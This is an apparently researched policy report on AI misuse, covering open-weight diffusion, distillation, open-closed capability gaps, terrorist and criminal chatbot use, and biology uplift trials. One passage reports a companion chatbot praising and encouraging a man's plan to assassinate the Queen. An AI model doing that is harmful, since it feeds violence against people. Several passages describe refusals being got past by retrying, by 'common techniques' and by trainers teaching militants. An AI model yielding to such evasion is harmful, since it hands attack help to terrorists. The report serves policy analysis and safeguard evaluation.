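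Safeguards can also fail when the user has no special access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that government testers from the United States and Britain found weaknesses in its filters before and after release. Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the filters. A provider can repair a model it hosts in this way, but not one that users have downloaded. The repair helps only if a friendly tester finds the weakness before an attacker does.

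Vetting does not remove that risk, but it lets a provider make its public filter much stricter. In June, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. A provider without vetted access has to allow many borderline requests so that honest security workers can do their jobs. Once it gives those workers separate access, it can block nearly all such requests from everyone else.

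## How AI capabilities spread beyond their developers, and how fast

Supporters of non-proliferation, open release and vetted access all expect dangerous capabilities to spread eventually, but they disagree about how long anyone can delay it. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments can gain valuable time by guarding chips, Narayanan and Kapoor expect such controls to fail, and Toner thinks falling costs often leave only a couple of years. They disagree partly because they are considering different ways for capabilities to spread, from training a new model to downloading a finished one.

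### Publishing the weights

Running an open-weight model can be cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had several models attack a simulated company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at advertised prices, one long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro.

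Trained refusals hardly slow users down. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques defeated the safeguards on Z.ai's next model in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but their result is consistent with AISI's findings.

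The main obstacle on this route is the developer's decision about releasing the weights. In August, Z.ai warned that its model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. That is enough time to warn some defenders but not to repair much software.

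Releasing a model's weights is permanent because deleting the original files does not affect copies on private machines. Users also alter released models, rename them and build them into other products, so even an honest company may not know that it is running one.

Developers have good reason to wait when tests leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous, because they can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. This is especially true in biology, where defences take years to build.

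Holding a capability back also requires every developer who has it to keep it closed. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of China's advanced AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release strong models with open weights. If seven developers had a dangerous capability, and each independently had an 80% chance of keeping it closed for a year, the chance that all seven would do so is about 21% (0.8^7). The 80% is invented, and the decisions are not really independent, since a single order from Beijing could stop all the Chinese releases.

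### Independent rediscovery and falling cost

Another developer can also build a similar model without copying anything. This takes chips, data, money and skilled staff, so at first only large companies and wealthy states can do it. They are slowed when leading developers keep their methods secret. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Ideas still leak, or spread when employees change jobs.

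Recent experience suggests that secrecy among leading developers does not gain much time. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, at least one competitor was already close behind.

Falling costs then bring in smaller developers. Pilz and colleagues describe the process with a simple formula, *p = f_a(f_h(i))*. A developer invests *i* dollars. The function *f_h* converts the money into computing power, and improves as chips get cheaper. The function *f_a* converts computing power into performance, *p*, and improves as researchers find more efficient methods. As both functions improve, two things happen:

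- The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it.
- The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach new levels first.

Suppose only a company with a vast budget can train a model with some new capability. A few years later a medium-sized firm can afford to train one, and later still an individual can. By then the large company has capabilities that neither of the others can develop. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders' advantage to grow, because the leaders also increase their spending faster than anyone else. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

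The leaders lose this advantage on tasks where performance nears its maximum. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now adds almost nothing. Face recognition is also close to its maximum on some tests, so a government with modest resources can have nearly the best system available. In biology, the leaders do not always come first, because some specialised models need far less computing power than a general chatbot.

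The access effect could spread capabilities quickly. If the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls by two-thirds every year, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two, $3.7 million after three and $1.2 million after four.

The measured rates Pilz and colleagues collected are close to that assumption. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold drop each year. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a drop of just over threefold each year. Three- to fourfold is a reasonable estimate, but the figures end in 2022, and differences in the rate compound. At fourfold a year, the $100 million model would cost about $390,000 after four years, and at tenfold it would cost $10,000.

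At the threefold rate, Zhang's gang of five, with at most $1 million, could afford to train the model after a little over four years. The microbiology graduate with less than $1,000 would have to wait more than ten. Neither is likely to have to wait that long, because someone else will probably have published a similar model by then. In *Open-weight models*, a list of findings, the research organisation Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best AI within a year or less. Chip controls can therefore delay a small group from training its own model by years, but keep the capability from that group for no more than about a year.

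### Distillation

A developer can also copy a hosted model's abilities without seeing its weights, by sending the stronger model a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Companies commonly use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor that uses it without the owner's permission saves much of the cost of research. But distillation still requires a capable model to start from, computing power and engineers, so it is practical for AI companies and states. Terrorists and gangs benefit only if the copier publishes the new model.

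Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models. The company said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a busy customer might reach legitimately. Anthropic also argued that the copies were unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards.

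In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), Anthropic similarly accused Z.ai, which it calls by its older name, Zhipu, of distilling the hacking abilities of leading US models. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records, which outsiders cannot check, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. However, the White House has made a similar claim. According to The Decoder, US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic.

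Anthropic says new defences have cut by 90% to 99% the data collected by distillers, who train their own models on another model's output. The most useful data is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives Anthropic's own measurements. A model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes a copied model worse at programming but still good at it.

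Anthropic also limits and closes suspicious accounts. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts and that its detection system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Anthropic acknowledges that distillers can get around these defences by moving to a provider that does less to stop them. To stop them, that provider would have to turn away paying customers, as Anthropic did when it gave up income on trillions of tokens.

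### Stolen weights and other people's accounts

Anyone who steals a model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads an open model can. Pilz and colleagues name rival companies, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A thief would need an insider or a way into the developer's systems, and then enough hardware to run the model. The developer's security slows theft, and RAND's five security levels describe the protection needed to stop each kind of attacker.

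How far a stolen model spreads depends on who steals it. A state that steals a leading model has a reason to keep it secret, because the model is worth more if rivals do not have it. An employee who leaks weights out of conviction would probably publish them, and a gang might sell them to several buyers.

Buying an account requires the least skill. A reseller opens accounts under false names, or in a country where the provider does business, and passes requests through them for a fee. The buyer needs only money and an internet connection. They get far less than a thief does, because the provider's filters still apply and it can close the account. According to 许, Anthropic has shut down some distillers' accounts within two hours of the start of an attack. That may be enough time for a fraudster who wants a hundred convincing emails, but not for someone who needs months of help with a difficult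 project, unless they can keep buying new accounts.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Publication reaches the most people, so the lag between the best closed models and the best open ones roughly measures how long a capability stays under its developer's control. Researchers usually calculate this lag by taking an open model's test score and finding how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

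*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models using an index that combines many tests on a common scale. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day every day after that. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

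Using its own index of general ability, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models had trailed the best models by an average of four months since January. It had found a gap of about three months in October 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has reported larger gaps. In May, it judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models (CAISI, 2026).

In July, government testers at AISI measured models' hacking ability with 70 short tasks, allowing five attempts at each, and with longer exercises in simulated networks. The main exercise was a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and on the 32-step attack it matched those released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months. The simulated networks had no defenders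 trying to stop the attack, so they were easier to attack than many real ones.

The newest test is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new networks with stronger security. Neither completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held", while the hacking ability that anyone can download had risen. Epoch AI's hacking index shows a similar gap. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, then the leading open model, scored about as well as the best closed models of March and April.

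| Source | Date (2026) | Open model | Ability | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best open models since January | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
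| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |
| AISI | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | 5 months, from Mythos 5 to the open weights |

None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. The nearest evidence is OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss in August 2025. The retrained open model roughly matched the closed o3 model in biology less than four months after o3's release.

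### Why the estimates differ

Some of the variation comes from the tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every test belongs to a particular era, so one set of tests cannot fairly compare models from several years. An old test that every new model passes cannot show a real gap between them. Developers can also prepare for public tests more easily than for secret ones. Small samples add error too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, advise caution because some of the hacking scores rest on only a few tests.

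An open model can also be close behind the best American models in general ability but much further behind in hacking. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it came out. But UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the two governments, found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference, since a model trained on another model's outputs might pick up some abilities better than others. Moonshot may also have trained the model less on hacking.

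The time gap between open and closed models measures how long ago a closed model reached the open model's current level, not how long the open model will need to catch up with today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a general index in June, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. By then the best closed model scored 60, and closing that difference could take more or less than 3.4 months.

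All these estimates count from a closed model's release, although its developer may have had the ability in private for months. Defenders outside the company can only start preparing when they get access, so the release date is usually the right starting point for them. Members of Project Glasswing got Mythos Preview in April. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that an open model with similar hacking abilities, GLM-5.3, had arrived after five months. Epoch AI scored GLM-5.3 slightly lower than Mythos Preview, at 160 points against 165. GLM-5.3 arrived sooner than the six to 12 months Anthropic forecast in June, though that forecast was about many companies and attackers need only one open model.

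### The House committees' report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the US House committees on homeland security and on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, often in ways that are hard to trace. The companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere as the report's main examples.

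The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner also claim that much of China's apparent progress comes from abilities taken from American models. They cite federal investigations that found Chinese developers using networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' answers. They add that American firms help supply training data for Chinese models. Smalley's account of the report includes no reply from the Chinese developers, and the three American companies did not immediately respond to her request for comment.

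Outsiders cannot check all of the evidence, because the committees relied partly on classified briefings. Some of it comes from Anthropic. The report's comparison between Zhipu's newest model and Mythos Preview repeats Anthropic's September analysis without naming the company, so it is not an independent finding. The federal investigations are better evidence that distillation took place, but they do not show how much of China's progress it explains. A claim that it explains "much" of that progress is difficult to test. The gap should widen in 2027 if distillation is the main cause, Anthropic's new defences work, and other American companies adopt similar ones.

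The committees also wrote that the idea of Chinese models being "safely six months behind" no longer holds in critical areas such as hacking. The measured gaps of four to seven months are close to six, but a six-month lag may not be safe, because that is a short time to repair the software of a power grid. The committees estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing power, which even a small gang could afford.

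### Whether Chinese developers will publish less

Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so a change of policy in Beijing could slow diffusion more than any American rule. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on overseas access to their best models. The options included a ban on public release. CNAS wrote in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* in October that China's new draft export controls signalled a possible shift away from its long support for open weights.

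The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites an April report that some Chinese developers had begun to keep their newest weights private because they could not afford to keep giving away expensive models. The article predicts a mixture of open and closed models.

China also has strong reasons to continue. American export controls have left its developers short of chips, and an analyst quoted in Scientific American says that publishing weights lets a company like Moonshot gain influence even when it lacks the hardware to serve every user. The Jamestown Foundation adds that developers around the world improve China's open models, which partly makes up for the shortage. China's draft export controls may also be less strict than they sound. AsiaOne reported in October 2026, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, that they exempt technology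 already public through open-source releases and would simplify licences for open-source exports.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out in August that observers had been predicting an end to open-weight releases since January 2025, "yet the open releases have kept coming". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft controls appeared. These continued releases are better evidence of current policy than a meeting where officials discussed options, though a final version of the controls could still change that policy.

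By Raschka's figures, the best American open model is about six months behind the closed leaders and the best Chinese one about three. If Chinese open releases stopped, new capabilities would therefore take roughly three months longer to become freely available. A halt would also affect only future models. Everyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly the hacking ability of a leading closed model from June 2026, would still have it.

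## How much AI adds to what terrorists can do

Terrorists can already use some of the world's best AI by subscribing to a hosted model or downloading an open one. How much they gain from it is harder to establish. The documented cases involve propaganda, guns and ordinary explosives, and they rarely show what the people involved could have done without AI. Controlled experiments can make that comparison, but most concern biological weapons, and there is no known case of a terrorist making such a weapon with AI.

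### Propaganda and translation

According to Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), Islamic State uses AI mostly for propaganda. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian give several examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Islamic State's Afghan branch made fake news bulletins with AI after the attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall in March 2024. Two months later, a computer-generated newsreader presented the story of an attack in Bamiyan, Afghanistan. Police cannot identify or arrest a computer-generated presenter. AI can also translate a message into languages that nobody in the group speaks.

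*Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that the researchers Yuri Neves and Emily Klein saw supporters of Islamic State and of right-wing groups swapping prompts in messaging channels and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

More propaganda does not necessarily bring more recruits. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that most of it fails, that many people who see extremist material reject it, and that groups often put people off with their brutality. Social media companies also employ large teams to find and remove propaganda.

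### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow, at Windsor Castle. A British court later convicted him of treason. Before the arrest, he had told an AI companion that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports that the chatbot called this "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. In these exchanges, the chatbot encouraged Chail but gave him no technical help.

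Later cases involve practical advice. Breaking Defense reports that police called the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. In May 2026, Indian investigators filed charges over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi. According to CSIS, they allege that the main defendant, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making a bomb. The attacker in a February 2026 school shooting in Canada also allegedly consulted ChatGPT beforehand.

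These cases are good evidence that attackers ask chatbots for help, but weak evidence that the help mattered. Some of the claims are still allegations, and the Delhi defendant also had YouTube. Police can read a suspect's chat history more easily than they can reconstruct a conversation with a friend. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more attackers will leave such records, even if AI makes none of them more dangerous.

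### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed evidence about an organised group comes from Nigeria. On 10 July 2026 Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*. The study draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two rival factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates the interviews to the summer of 2025 and early 2026. The factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and a group usually known as JAS.

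Former members said that both factions had set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who asked the AI and sent back an answer. The units used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Before an attack, they asked for help with explosives and with identifying captured equipment. They sought tactical advice during the fighting and reviewed afterwards what had gone wrong. ADF Magazine reports that ISWAP commanders turned to AI when trenches around military bases blocked their attacks.

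The interviewees thought AI had made them more effective. One said it had made the group's bombs more powerful. Another recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and said the group had since learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. A third told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026).

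The AI skills arrived through the same networks that had long spread knowledge of weapons and drones. Former ISWAP members said that foreign trainers repeatedly visited their camps between 2023 and 2025, bringing laptops and teaching them how to get round refusals. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The units also kept accounts with several AI companies so they could switch if a provider blocked one. A developer that tests its safeguards against one person who gives up after a few refusals will therefore learn little about how well those safeguards work against such a group.

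The study does not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities, and Juelich does not claim that AI enabled any attack they could not otherwise have carried out. The study does not compare them with a faction that lacked AI, and years of fighting or advice from the foreign trainers could also explain the stronger bombs and smaller assaults. Former members may exaggerate or misremember. According to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), Juelich had worked on the case for almost a decade. This helped her win former members' trust, but it does not establish whether AI caused the changes they described.

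ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so what they said about 2025 may be second-hand. Most of their direct experience was with models that were less capable than those of late 2026 and had different safeguards. Even so, members of two factions hostile to each other described similar arrangements, so their accounts are less likely to be invented.

### Why sceptics expect small changes

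Byman and Subrahmanian argue that terrorist groups are cautious about new weapons because a failed bomb wastes scarce materials and embarrasses the group, and every experiment gives the police another chance to notice. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and groups keep using them because they work. Byman and Subrahmanian's brief does not discuss Juelich's study, which is dated the same day.

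Byman and Subrahmanian also doubt that a lack of information is the main obstacle for most attackers. Much of what a chatbot can tell attackers is already online, although AI organises it faster and adapts it to the user. Many attacks fail because the attacker panics, makes elementary mistakes or cannot manage the logistics. A complex operation also needs money, secrecy and people who trust one another. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" and few additional sophisticated attacks.

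Motive also limits the use of biological weapons. Most groups want political results and depend on supporters whom a disease could also kill. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes the same point about groups with close ties to the local people who supply their recruits and money. Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about those without this restraint, such as cults like Aum Shinrikyo and the people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose.

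Some sceptics add that when security services prepare for an imagined catastrophe, they have less time to deal with the knives, vehicles and guns that attackers actually use. They point out that governments spent years warning of destructive cyberattacks by terrorists that did not happen.

Boko Haram's factions used ordinary commercial chatbots to improve ordinary attacks, as Byman and Subrahmanian would predict. This fits less well with their view that AI will matter most in areas such as propaganda, recruitment and fraud. In December, Byman wrote in an editor's note to Juelich's article that terrorist groups were eagerly turning to AI "for far more than propaganda". He was introducing Juelich's argument, so he may not have changed his mind, but the July brief did call for regular reappraisals.

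### Better conventional attacks

Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, agrees that terrorists will mostly use guns and bombs, but this alarms him. He argues in Breaking Defense that AI companies have concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected the conventional attacks that already kill thousands of people a year. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which by his count killed five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, and thinks AI could help terrorists with all three.

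The comparison only partly supports his argument. The Oklahoma City bombers learned what they needed from military training, manuals and a novel, so the knowledge was available long before chatbots. His other example contrasts a shooting in San Bernardino, which killed 14, with the Islamic State attacks in Paris, which killed 130. The Paris attackers had the support of an organisation, which a chatbot does not provide. AI could still help someone who has the will and the materials but would never have found or understood the right manual.

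A government test suggests that a terrorist could quickly get an attack plan from an AI chatbot. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that each produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours, two for mass-casualty bombings and two for attacks on the electricity grid. Every platform's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

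GAO acknowledged that the information was not new. It thought AI had reduced weeks or months of work to hours, but this is hard to verify without a second team doing the same job without AI. The test also stopped at planning, and Byman and Subrahmanian think many attacks fail at the next stage. The test is stronger evidence about safeguards than about how much AI adds. Together with Juelich's interviews, it suggests that persistent users could get around the protections against conventional attacks until at least spring 2026.

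Brobst wants AI companies to hire experts on terrorism and conventional weapons, report suspicious accounts to the authorities, and make models more reluctant to translate weapons manuals. The last proposal faces the same difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor describe with phishing, because a soldier and a militant who each want to use captured equipment may send identical requests.

Juelich also co-wrote the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) with Stephen Casper and others. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work back to the likely causes. The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack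 may occur.

Predictions about how the first attack will happen are hard to test before one occurs, and years without an attack would not necessarily refute them. So although falsifiable predictions are more useful than vague warnings, these do little to settle the disagreement with the sceptics, which is mainly about how likely such an attack is.

### Trials of novices in biology

An uplift trial compares what one group achieves with an AI model to what another achieves with something else, usually a search engine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, describes two early trials. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped 100 people answer questions about creating biological threats, and RAND asked teams to write attack plans. Neither trial found that AI gave a statistically significant benefit over using the internet or working without AI.

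A written plan does not show that someone can carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) therefore tested people with minimal laboratory experience on five practical tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus. The study randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI. The investigators did not know who was in which group, and they fixed their method of analysis in advance. It was the largest public randomised trial of its kind. The few earlier laboratory studies had mostly involved ten people or fewer, or had been short.

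*BioTIER* (2026) summarises the result as no significant overall uplift, with signs of some help on individual tasks. Many people in both groups failed to complete the whole sequence, which made it hard to detect a difference between them. When success is rare, even a large effect takes a large trial to detect. If 0.5% of unaided people succeeded and AI tripled that to 1.5%, a trial would need roughly 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

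AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI answered correctly over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. That makes them about three and a half times as accurate. The paper gives the increase in accuracy as 4.16 times, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). On one virology test, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

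Developers also run trials before they release a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which 20 people acted as novice attackers and wrote a plan for producing a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or the existing model Kimi K3. The developer concluded that neither model offered material uplift, but warned that one unusual result had a large effect and that the estimates were uncertain. The trial mainly tested whether Beam would help more than a model people could already use, so it cannot by itself show how much more either model helps than a search engine.

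| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 people | Internet only | GPT-4 | At most a mild gain, not significant |
| RAND | Teams writing attack plans | Teams without AI | Early chatbots | No significant difference |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* | Novices in a laboratory | Novices without AI | Mid-2025 | No significant overall gain; some signs of help on single tasks |
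| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Novices at a computer | Internet only | Early 2026 or before | Accuracy up from about 5% to over 17% |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 20 people writing plans | Kimi K3 | Early version of Beam, 2026 | No material uplift from either model |

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger trial, which compared an unreleased model with ordinary internet access. The researchers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried to spread people with AI experience evenly among the groups, which matters because a skilled user may get far more from the same model than a beginner.

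The laboratory result is the most reassuring evidence on biology, but it is becoming outdated. The best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months in general ability, so by December 2026 anyone could download a model more capable overall than those the novices used in mid-2025. The trial cannot show whether the newer models would also help more with laboratory work.

### Why a test score is not a weapon

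Tests of biological knowledge mostly consist of questions answered on a screen. They leave out what *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* calls "tacit knowledge", which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A baker can follow a recipe exactly and still ruin the bread because the recipe cannot show how the dough should feel.

An attacker needs a laboratory and materials as well as knowledge, so a model that answers every question correctly removes only one obstacle. This is why the same kind of help can more than triple novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks yet make no clear difference to their work in a laboratory.

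*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes AI systems that can plan and carry out physical experiments by themselves. With such a system, an attacker who had access to suitable automated equipment might need less practical skill, though getting that access would be another obstacle.

The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can spot a bad answer. Trials of novices are therefore least informative about someone like Zhang's radicalised microbiology graduate, who already knows how to work in a laboratory.

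### Attempts, successes and deaths

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* divides the risk of catastrophic terrorism into how often people attempt an attack, how often those attempts succeed, and how much harm a successful attack does. Uplift trials deal mainly with the chance of success, so even a perfect trial would measure only part of the risk.

Suppose that people make 200 attempts a year and that each has a 0.5% chance of succeeding:

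200 × 0.005 = 1 success a year

If terrorists make 200 attempts, each with a 0.5% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is one. AI could raise that number to three by tripling either the chance of success, to 1.5%, or the number of attempts, to 600. In the second case, a trial could correctly find that AI does not make any single attempt more likely to succeed, even though the expected number of successful attacks has tripled.

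AI could increase the number of attempted attacks by encouraging people, as Chail's chatbot did, or by making a difficult plan look feasible. It could also reduce the number if it helps the police find plotters sooner, or if providers report alarming conversations. Wars could also lead to more attempts, because they leave behind more radicalised people with experience of fighting.

An average can also hide large differences between attackers. In the same example, ten trained attackers with a 5% chance each would account for half of the one expected success, and 190 novices for the other half. If AI raised the trained attackers' chance to 20% but did nothing for the novices, expected successes would rise from one to 2.5, yet a trial that tested only novices would find no uplift.

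Biology gets so much attention, despite the reassuring trials, because a biological attack could be so severe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models achieved certain test results by early 2026. The institute also concluded that the experts had underestimated what existing models could do.

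These estimates are judgements about an extremely rare event, and "human-caused" is broader than terrorism. The higher figure also depends on test results, which are weak evidence of laboratory skill. But a 1.5% annual chance of 100,000 deaths averages 1,500 deaths a year, and a worse epidemic would raise that average. Conventional terrorist attacks kill thousands of people a year, so on these estimates AI companies have reason to guard against both human-caused epidemics and conventional attacks.

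## Whether criminals or defenders gain more from AI

Criminals attack far more often than terrorists, so there is more evidence of how criminals use AI. Most of this evidence concerns hacking, where attackers leave traces on the systems they enter and providers of hosted models can read users' requests. Much less is known about the scale of AI-assisted fraud.

### Fraud and faked images

Nobody has a reliable count of AI-assisted fraud. Police and banks record how much a victim lost, but they rarely learn whether a person or a model wrote the message that fooled the victim. Totals for online fraud therefore include many crimes committed without AI, and counts of cases reported as involving AI miss those where the victim never noticed it.

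AI may matter most by making fraud cheaper. Suppose a fraudster spends $10 worth of time on a message tailored to one person, and one message in 1,000 brings in $2,000. Each message earns $2 on average, a loss of $8, so the fraudster will bother only with unusually rich targets. If a model writes the message for one cent, the average profit is $1.99, and almost anyone becomes worth targeting. The figures are invented, but they show how AI could bring fraud to new victims without making any single message more convincing.

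A hosted model or an old open-weight one can write such messages, so keeping the newest models from criminals would do little to stop this kind of fraud.

Faked sexual images are also hard to count, because surveys miss victims who do not know the images exist. Restricting new models would not help much either, since open models that can make such images are already public.

### The accounts that Anthropic banned

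*Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. All of them used hosted models. Of these accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to write malicious software, and only about 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network after breaking in. The law firm says it had already seen AI improve criminals' phishing messages.

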